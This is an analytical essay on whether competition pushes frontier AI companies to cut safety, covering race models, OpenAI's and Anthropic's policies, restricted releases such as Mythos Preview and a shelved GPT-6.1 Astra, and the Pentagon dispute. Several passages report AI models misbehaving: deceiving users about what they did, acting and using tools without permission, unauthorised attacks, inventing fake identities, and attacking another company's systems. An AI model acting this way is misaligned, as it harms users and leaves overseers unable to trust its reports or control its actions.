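Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that three companies racing each other would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If all three adopted the same limit on the share of computing they use for research, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. If only one company adopted the limit, its rivals would slow down only partly, and much of the benefit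 would be lost.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would choose to race at that speed. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight as forecasts. The finding that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule is more believable, because the much simpler two-company example also suggests it.

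### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires in an area of capability if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change. It must also keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

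Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse a model for hacking, and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could drop to 70% and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival had published its weights and users had stripped out the safeguards, almost any protection would be more than the rival's. The main limit would then be OpenAI's own judgment that overall risk had not meaningfully increased. That judgment is easiest to defend when the rival's model is already causing the damage, as in the example of the board that prefers 7 to 4.

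Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after OpenAI published it. A less noticed passage in the same framework may matter more. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. Rivals' conduct can therefore affect an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or having to announce a change.

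Using the clause leaves a public record, which is one advantage it has over a vague intention to stay competitive. The clause might even discourage a rival from skimping on safeguards, if the rival expected OpenAI to do the same and take away its advantage. But it wouldn't deter a company that doesn't care whether OpenAI relaxes its safeguards.

OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 framework when it classified Astra as Critical, and it responded by strengthening its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported the planned rewrite in August. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, says the company is still codifying its new practices. OpenAI's decision to keep or drop the rival clause in the new text will show how it now sees the trade-off.

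In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop development. In the table's terms, it had promised to accept 4 if its rivals released early. Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, it would only let the least careful ones set the pace.

That is a reasonable argument if the harm would occur no matter which company caused it. It is weaker if Anthropic's own models would add to the harm, or if stopping would have persuaded a rival or a government to act. The old promise also gave rivals more reason to release early. A rival gains $4 billion by releasing early if it knows the company will wait no matter what, compared with $3 billion if it expects the company to release as well. A promise to wait only as long as others wait would reduce that incentive, but the other companies would have to be able to check it.

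Competition may not be the only reason Anthropic prefers looser rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that fixed lists of safety requirements have repeatedly caused trouble in the company's own framework. He says that requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of compliance work, while some of the largest risks aren't on the list. He doesn't offer this as an explanation of the February decision, but it would also be a reason to avoid a rigid promise to stop.

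If Anthropic dropped the promise because of competition, it should be willing to restore it once its main rivals make the same promise, but if the problem was rigidity, it would still refuse. Anthropic could settle which reason applied by naming the commitments from rivals that would be enough for it to restore the promise. Until then, the change is good evidence that competition affects what a company will promise, but not that Anthropic released a particular model with weaker safeguards.

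### Testing time and launch dates

If competition makes companies release models earlier, we would expect them to spend less time testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from spring 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Competition could explain this, but so could better tools. OpenAI's April 2025 framework relies on automated tests that the company can run on every covered model, with slower expert studies when the results call for them. Automation can shorten a review without reducing the amount of testing.

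The number of days spent on testing is a poor measure of whether a company is cutting back. It is more useful to know whether the company dropped expert studies it used to require, whether outside testers had time to finish, and whether anyone acted on what they found. More capable models also need more testing, since there are more things they might do wrong. A company that keeps its testing time constant while its models improve quickly may still be cutting back.

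Reports about staffing are hard to interpret too. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report is right, OpenAI could have reorganised for many reasons besides competition.

OpenAI adopted new monitoring even though a rival without it could spend the extra computing, which Constantin put at about 20%, on serving customers or training its next model. However, it did so after its models had broken into another company's systems, when doing nothing would have harmed OpenAI too.

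AI companies sometimes launch models at nearly the same time. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day, March 14, 2023. Neither company could have built its model in response to the other's announcement, since training and testing take months. At most, one of them could have shifted the release date of a finished model slightly. Companies that buy similar chips and follow similar research will often finish at similar times, so near-simultaneous launches are weak evidence about safety unless somebody can show that a company cut short a planned test to make the date.

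### A race or just fast progress?

AI companies would release models quickly even if they had no rivals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, because Claude wrote most of it. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Still, a monopolist with the same tools would produce better models faster and would want to sell them.

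AI companies are racing when competition leads them to release models sooner than they themselves think wise. The best evidence would be a decision that changed because of a rival. Suppose a company's safety staff ask for eight weeks of testing and the executives agree. In the fifth week a competitor announces a similar model, and the executives launch the next day, with no new test results. This would be racing, but it would be ordinary fast progress if they had launched early because the tests had gone well. An outsider who sees only the launch date can't tell which happened, but someone with access to internal records could.

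Another sign is that a company would accept a delay if everyone else did, but refuses to delay alone. Something like this happened in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slower pace. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) accepts their claim that the industry is moving too quickly and that no company can change this by itself.

Such statements fit the definition of a race closely, but they are easy to make. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics see another motive, since government limits on development could protect the established companies and their profits. Saying that nobody can slow down alone also gives a chief executive an excuse for not trying. The statements would be more convincing if the companies said in advance what they would delay, by how long, and which rivals would have to do the same.

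### The argument for staying at the frontier

The usual argument for continuing to build AI despite thinking it dangerous is that a careful company has to stay at the frontier, meaning among the developers of the most capable models, to have any influence. According to this argument, a company that drops out will lose the chance to study the most dangerous systems first-hand, governments will have less reason to listen to it, and less careful companies will build the same models anyway.

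Amodei gives some support for this. Anthropic backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that make AI developers more open about safety. He also thinks that Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding security flaws, convinced many policymakers that the risks were real. A company far behind the frontier couldn't have provided that evidence. But Anthropic helped to create the danger, and other companies might have revealed it a few months later.

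The main objection is that another strong competitor makes everyone go faster. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with public capabilities, a leader that is a full point ahead takes complete precautions. If a careful newcomer arrives only 0.2 points behind, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2, so even a sincere newcomer can make a disaster more likely. Gan also finds that adding companies makes each of them race harder, at least when the industry's overall danger doesn't depend on the number of companies.

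*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related objection, that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, and rejects the view that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. If the objection is right, a company that speeds up to stay ahead of reckless rivals may be causing some of their recklessness.

These objections are strongest against a company that joins a race with one clear leader. They are weaker when several companies are close together, because one company's departure then changes the others' incentives less. In most of the models, the companies are also alike, so the models can't show what happens when one is unusually careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do find that a cautious public entrant can help in some circumstances, though a government project doesn't have to satisfy investors.

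A company can also use the argument for staying at the frontier to justify each new release and dropping any safeguard that its rivals don't have. A company that makes the argument sincerely should be able to say which releases it would refuse to make, even if refusing meant losing its place at the frontier. Otherwise nobody can distinguish its policy from that of a company that only wants to win.

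A company can sometimes stay at the frontier without a general release. It can build a highly capable model, study it, show it to governments and sell it to a few hundred vetted customers. It needs enough income to pay for the next model, which may eventually push it towards wider access, but its influence on safety comes mostly from having the model and understanding it.

### China and open weights

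American companies also say they can't slow down because of China. Amodei argues that democracies need to stay ahead because powerful AI may become the main source of military and economic strength. He compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, he also accepts that the perceived need to keep a lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down.

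How much risk competition justifies depends on how bad it is to come second. In the two-country model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage. If that advantage is 0.9, losing is worth only 0.1, so both countries have a strong reason to race. If it is 0.2, losing is worth 0.8, and neither country should accept much risk of disaster to avoid second place. According to an article in Lawfare, there may be no race to win, because military AI has no finish line and AI products show few of the network effects that would let the first company keep its market. Competitors also copy new methods quickly, so a country that races ahead may speed up their progress.

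Even if Amodei is right about China, his argument supports building capable models more than releasing them widely. Governments and vetted hospitals and banks can use a model that isn't available to the public. A general release gives foreign developers more chances to study the model and train their own systems on its answers, which could shrink the lead that the release was supposed to protect.

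Competition from open weights affects access more directly. Suppose a company has a model that finds serious software flaws, and it expects someone to publish the weights of an equally capable model in six months. Withholding its own model would keep the ability from attackers for six months at most, but the company can use that time to help defenders repair their systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window" and says defenders should have advanced AI before offensive abilities become widely available. The expected open model is therefore a good reason to release the company's model promptly to a restricted group of defenders, but a much weaker reason for a general release, which would give attackers the same tool six months early.

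Open publication could also weaken the race. Gan finds that if every company published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, companies are much less open. They publish late and keep some research private, and what they do publish also reaches foreign rivals. Publishing a model's weights also releases its dangerous abilities along with the knowledge. Open models may still reduce the reward for being first, since customers won't pay much for a lead that lasts a few weeks. In the two-company example, cutting that reward from 14 to 9 was enough to make waiting worthwhile for a company that trusted its rival, but a publisher of open weights elsewhere may never have agreed to wait.

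## When a company withholds a model, is the reason safety or business?

Companies usually withhold models for both safety and business reasons, and in several well-known cases outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. The clearest example of a company giving up revenue on principle is Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that September. Both companies probably lost sales as a result, but a company that cared only about profit might have made the same choices.

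The motive matters because it helps predict what the company will do next. A company that holds back a dangerous model only because it lacks the computers to run it will release the model once it has them.

For each decision, we can ask what the company withheld and from whom, what reason it gave, how much money the decision cost or earned it, and what its rivals did. Then we can ask whether profit alone would have led to the same decision. If so, the decision is weak evidence that the company was being cautious, even if it made the public safer.

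| Decision | Reason the company gave | Known cost to the company | Did it give up revenue for caution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, staged release (2019) | Misuse, such as fake news | None, since OpenAI had no product | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, selected organisations only (April 2026) | Attackers could use it | Up to $100 million in credits, plus unknown lost sales | Probably, for about nine weeks |
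| GPT-6.1 Astra, no release (September 2026) | Deception, and acting without permission | Unknown lost sales | Probably, but it also avoided selling a faulty product |
| Claude, two military uses refused (February 2026) | Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | A $200 million contract, and much more at risk | Yes |
| Claude, competitors cut off (2025) | Scarce capacity and broken terms | Some lost sales | No |
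| Claude, companies owned from China refused (2025) | National security and competition | Low hundreds of millions of dollars | Public evidence can't settle it |
| Meta's newest model, no open weights (2026) | Safety, among other reasons | Unknown | Public evidence can't settle it |

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. Critics called the delay a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two Brown University graduates had published their own copy, made with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time, so we can't tell from this episode whether it would have withheld the model if that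 had meant losing money.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had a great deal to sell when it announced, on April 7, 2026, that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it to eleven outside partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Those organisations were to use it to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had never before published a model card (a technical report on a model's abilities and risks) for a model it wasn't selling.

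The danger was real. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that let attackers crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Maintainers have since fixed both.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The lost sales are harder to estimate. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $30 billion in April. If a general release would have raised that by 10%, nine weeks without one cost about $520 million in sales. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter, so the company's accounts show no such loss, but a general release might have made revenue grow faster.

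Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company said a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built.

Seven days later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 came with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Vetted partners received Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted.

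Anthropic filed confidential papers for its share sale on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026). Fortune (2026) pointed out that Fable 5 arrived just over a week later. A company about to show its accounts to investors has an obvious reason to put its best model on sale.

There are more innocent explanations for the seven days. Anthropic may have been finishing the safeguards when it wrote the June 2 post. That post called making safeguards both strong and precise a major challenge, so Anthropic may also have accepted strong ones that blocked many harmless requests. Test records would help to settle the matter. The share sale probably made little difference if the safeguards met a standard that Anthropic had set in advance, but it probably mattered if Anthropic lowered the standard in the first week of June.

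Both models soon went offline for a while, but that was because of a US export order, not a decision by Anthropic.

### Computing capacity and publicity

Anthropic may have restricted Mythos Preview partly because it lacked the computing capacity to run the model for everyone. Once their free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote. A high price can mean a model is expensive to run. Anthropic was still short of computing capacity months later. A company with too little capacity to serve everyone loses little by serving a few dozen partners first.

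A shortage of computing capacity doesn't explain the remaining restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, and Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, are the same underlying model. A request should therefore take about as much computing on either. Anthropic withholds from the public help with the parts of cybersecurity and biology that Fable's safeguards block.

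Those restrictions also cost Anthropic fairly little business. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. The difference came from tasks in which the safeguards intervened, and most customers would hardly notice it. The original restriction cost Anthropic much more, so its willingness to continue the present one is weaker evidence of how it would treat a model that it couldn't sell at all.

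Anthropic also doesn't seem to be using scarcity to charge more. For Mythos 5.2, customers pay from $8 for every million tokens they send and from $40 for every million the model writes, 68% less than for Mythos Preview. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI sells to anyone.

Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is a good way to advertise how capable it is, and Fortune noted in April that Glasswing also brought Anthropic closer to some very large companies. The restriction probably helped its reputation with customers and investors. But outsiders could check the repaired flaws, so Anthropic was not inventing the danger, and a company interested only in attention could have announced the same results and launched the model the next day. Anthropic surely noticed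 the benefit, and only internal records could show whether it would have held the model back without that benefit.

### Astra and OpenAI's vetted users

OpenAI's competing programme for vetted security users is called Daybreak Access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in the programme got GPT-6 Astra first, on September 3, and that paying customers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the strongest security features for a small group of trusted testers, as it had told Axios two days earlier it would.

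Anthropic's partners had a head start of nine weeks, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a few days isn't enough. By early June its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the slow part was checking, reporting and repairing them. A hospital software company could scan its code with Astra in an afternoon and still need a month to get a repair to every hospital. The public's protection therefore depended mostly on OpenAI's safeguards and its continuing limits on the strongest features.

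OpenAI did accept some delay before the launch, even though its closest rival was not slowing down. On August 7 it told Axios that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, so it would expand testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some other model work on August 18, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on.

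OpenAI could have made its August changes for business reasons as well as out of caution. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the changes to the evidence about Astra and to the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A second attack could have brought lawsuits and new regulation, so a company that cared only about its own interests might well have tightened its security too.

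Competition also limited how long restricting Mythos could protect anybody. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, but OpenAI took only three. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, and described the company as striving to regain the initiative. Glasswing's first partners therefore had a Mythos-class model for about five months before a second company released one.

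### Who gets the head start?

Critics object that selective access favours companies that are already large. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought the danger from Mythos might justify a huge investment in repairing software first. But he called the plan "bad news for those of us who are not trusted partners".

Early access can bring a commercial advantage as well as protection. The launch partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. A start-up competing with CrowdStrike lacked a tool that CrowdStrike's engineers were already using, and the start-up's customers may have noticed. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were also partners, and all four own shares in Anthropic and supply it with computing or chips.

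Anthropic replies that some software matters far more than the rest. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, it protects hundreds of millions of people, while a small company's repair may protect a few thousand. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organisations that joined in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Giving fewer organisations access also makes it easier to stop the model or details of unrepaired flaws from leaking. Volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply for access too, although many have no company backing them.

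This defence works well for including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation in April. It works less well for companies that sell security tools, though they do protect many other people's computers. It also gets weaker with time. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By then it had admitted about 200, at most one in a thousand.

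Letting organisations apply for access is fairer than inviting them, as long as small ones have a real chance of being accepted. Since October 6, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's models, and the original Glasswing members have moved into one of those levels. If Anthropic published how many applicants of each size it accepts, outsiders could easily check whether small organisations have that chance.

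By default, Anthropic stores 30 days of records on how customers use Mythos models. It is preparing a system that would check for misuse in records that customers store themselves, which should address some complaints about data retention while keeping the monitoring.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further on September 28, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). It had planned to launch the model in October.

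Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less truthful with users about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

The news that Astra 6.1 had been scrapped came at a bad time for OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it broke a day before DevDay, the company's developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He also thinks rivals might take advantage of the delay, especially those trying to catch up.

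Nobody has published what the decision cost. The poor reception of GPT-6.2 Astra can explain at most two weeks of OpenAI's flat revenue in October and November, because that model came out on November 17. The lack of a new flagship may explain some of the rest, but OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and released two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, in the meantime (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*).

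One way to separate safety reasons from business reasons is to ask whether a company that cared only about profit would have released the model. The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would have hurt paying customers directly, so avoiding them was good business. If a law firm asked the model to tidy a folder of contracts, and it emailed three of the firm's clients for missing pages and then reported that it had only renamed some files, the firm would be furious and might cancel its subscription. Mythos Preview was different, because most of the people it endangered were strangers whose systems a customer might attack.

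Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was stricter than its customers required. On the day the news broke, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson describes the model inventing fake identities to deceive software developers. Customers were buying it anyway, so they would probably have bought its successor too, at least until something went wrong.

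Jackson expected people to dismiss OpenAI's announcement as a way to attract investors and the public. He argued that investors had lately reacted badly to talk of safety problems, and that OpenAI must have known this. Publicity is therefore a weaker explanation here than it was for Mythos. Anthropic had announced a model that worked extremely well and kept it for defenders, while OpenAI admitted that its new flagship was less honest than the old one.

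OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as people intend. It took fewer improper actions in simulated office tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle to its work, such as a missing file.

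These results fit a rule that a new model must behave roughly as well as the one it replaces. Such a rule would have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra and let GPT-6.2 Astra through. It protects against a sudden decline, but if GPT-6 Astra already attacks too often, a successor that attacks just as often still passes.

Early users of GPT-6.2 Astra complained that it got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing its work. OpenAI believed that some reviewers had missed its last-minute improvements. Developers often adjust a model until launch, so although these changes might mean that OpenAI was hurrying to replace the model it had shelved, they are weak evidence that it cut short its safety work.

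### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what one customer could use its models for. Under a July 2025 contract, Claude became the first frontier model approved for classified government networks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon later asked Anthropic to waive both limits. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the contract under negotiation was worth $200 million.

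The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". According to S&P Global, it argued that a private company could not dictate how the government used its tools in a national security emergency. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's executives. Anthropic still refused, saying that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

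On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared the company a supply-chain risk and said that no business working with the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic" (Venable, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*). Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work with the military and rent computers to Anthropic, so that ban, taken literally, could have shut the company down.

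Anthropic told a court in March that the government's actions could cost it "hundreds of millions of dollars" in the near term, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI, a competitor, replaced Anthropic within about a day, announcing an agreement to supply the department's classified networks and saying that it had kept limits on the same two uses.

The government designated Anthropic under two statutes, which is why the later court decisions look contradictory. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked one designation in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. In a decision quoted by Fortune (2026), she wrote that neither the Constitution nor the statute allowed "sweeping penalties" based mainly on Anthropic's criticism of the administration's views. The other designation went to the appeals court in Washington (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026),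 which upheld it in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic's court win in California did not bring the Pentagon back as a customer. The ruling left the department free to choose other suppliers, and it planned to stop using Anthropic's products by September 30 (Outlook Business, *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*). After the ruling, senior official Emil Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk for the department and its contractors (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*).

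The refusal also had commercial benefits. Many people admired it, Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart that weekend, and it may have pleased employees and recruits. But it is hard to believe that executives would accept a government blacklist for the publicity. Anthropic also kept its limits after seeing the penalty, when giving way might have ended the dispute. This is good evidence that the company will sometimes give up revenue for a principle.

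This case is weaker evidence about releases. The contract was worth little to a company that took in many billions of dollars a quarter, and most customers never use Claude for surveillance or weapons. Withholding a finished model from everyone would cost far more. Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the whole prospectus, thinks Anthropic played down to investors how willing it is to accept real costs for safety. If he is right, shareholders may be surprised the next time it accepts them.

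### Limits that protect the business

Competition usually pushes companies to release models sooner and to more people, as the two-company example showed. But it can also make them refuse customers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using their models to develop competing ones. These bans cover the companies' weakest models as well as their strongest, so the danger of a particular model can't be the main reason for them.

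Anthropic has cut off competitors too. In June 2025, with only a few days' notice, it ended most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a start-up making tools for programmers. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, gave two business reasons, saying that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity.

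Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using Claude's coding tools. It said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. That exception is useful because rivals have the skill to find dangerous faults and no reason to hide them.

Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies is harder to classify. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic warned that such companies might have to share data with the Chinese government or help its armed forces. It also said that they could use Claude to improve their own models and compete with American companies. The lost revenue doesn't prove that the motive was safety, because a company might accept such a loss just to slow down its competitors.

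Much of that worry concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model millions of questions and trains a cheaper model to give similar answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. AI companies respond by checking customers' identities, closing suspicious accounts and showing less of what a model does before it answers.

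These measures have a safety argument behind them, since a copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. But a company worried only about safety could let a developer with good safeguards copy its model, and the terms contain no such exception. When OpenAI began hiding the full reasoning of its new models from users in September 2024, it openly listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons. Hiding the reasoning protects OpenAI's investment, but it also makes it harder for outside researchers to see why a model did something wrong.

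### Meta and open weights

Meta has moved away from publishing its best models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models were good for the world and for Meta, because selling access to models wasn't its business. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, citing new safety risks. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions.

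Safety could explain the change, because Meta can't recall a model once it has published the weights. Money could also explain it, because Meta had by then spent enormous sums on researchers and computers, and publishing the weights would have given competitors the results. One test is whether Meta publishes a weaker model that poses little danger but would still be useful to rivals. If it keeps that model closed too, the reason is probably commercial.

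OpenAI's reason for delaying its own open model is similarly unclear. The OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records that Sam Altman postponed the release in July 2025 for more safety tests and pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back afterwards. That is a good reason for extra care, but Moonshot AI had just published a strong open model, and OpenAI may have wanted more time to avoid an embarrassing comparison. It released its model about a month later. The delay cost OpenAI little direct revenue because it was giving the weights away, and without knowing what changed in that month, we can't tell which reason was stronger.

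### Keeping the best models for research

A company can also withhold a model because it wants to use the model itself. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan in its prospectus is to "close the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. He reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

Suppose a company has a cluster of computers that could earn $2 billion a quarter by running its best model for customers. Its researchers could instead use the cluster and the model to finish the next model a month early. If the next model will earn $9 billion a quarter, an extra month of sales is worth $3 billion, so keeping the current model private is more profitable than selling it. The company could say it was delaying the release out of caution, and outsiders would be unable to tell whether the reason was safety or profit.

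A company's internal use of a model can sometimes show whether it is withholding the model for safety or business reasons. If it withholds a model because the model deceives people and exceeds its instructions, it should limit internal use as well, since staff and their systems face the same problem. A company that gives the same model unrestricted access to its research computers is not acting on the danger it describes. This test doesn't work when the danger comes from malicious customers, as with Mythos Preview, because a company can reasonably trust its own security staff with a tool that it wouldn't sell to strangers.

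OpenAI has done some of what the test requires. When it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that development had to be safe both inside the company and when models reached users. OpenAI still planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. According to Fortune (2026), it had also deactivated another unreleased model, which played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face. That attack came from models under internal testing, so refusing to sell them had not been enough to protect other companies.

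## Can OpenAI's foundation stop a release?

The OpenAI Foundation can legally stop a release, even if the chief executive has approved it and the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee holds this power. The committee's chair has testified that it formally requested delays twice. There is no public record of it halting a model that management wanted to launch, so we don't know what would happen if the committee and management disagreed about a release with billions of dollars at stake.

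### The original design

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission, so it had no duty to maximise profit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission.

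OpenAI also capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. A cap that high would rarely affect a decision about releasing a model, because an investor who has made five times her money gains as much from the next profitable launch as she would without a cap. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, for instance by reaching AGI first, so it would give investors less reason to want a huge gamble to get there.

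OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised that if a safer project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In simple race models, a leader cuts its precautions because a rival is close behind, so it would no longer have that reason to cut them if the rival stopped competing.

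However, OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and the Charter leaves the details to be settled case by case. The Charter also doesn't cover what happens if three companies get close at the same time, which now looks more likely than a single leader. The promise is still on OpenAI's website, but Not For Private Gain found little public sign of how the company regards it today.

### November 2023

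On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board used its strongest power when four of its six members dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who dismissed him, also signed. Altman returned within days, under a mostly new board.

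If the directors had held firm, they would have kept full control of OpenAI, but it would have had only a few dozen employees and run on Microsoft's servers. They also gave almost no public explanation of what Altman had done, which made it hard for staff or investors to take their side.

Altman's removal is weaker evidence about whether the foundation can stop a release, because the independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the review also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

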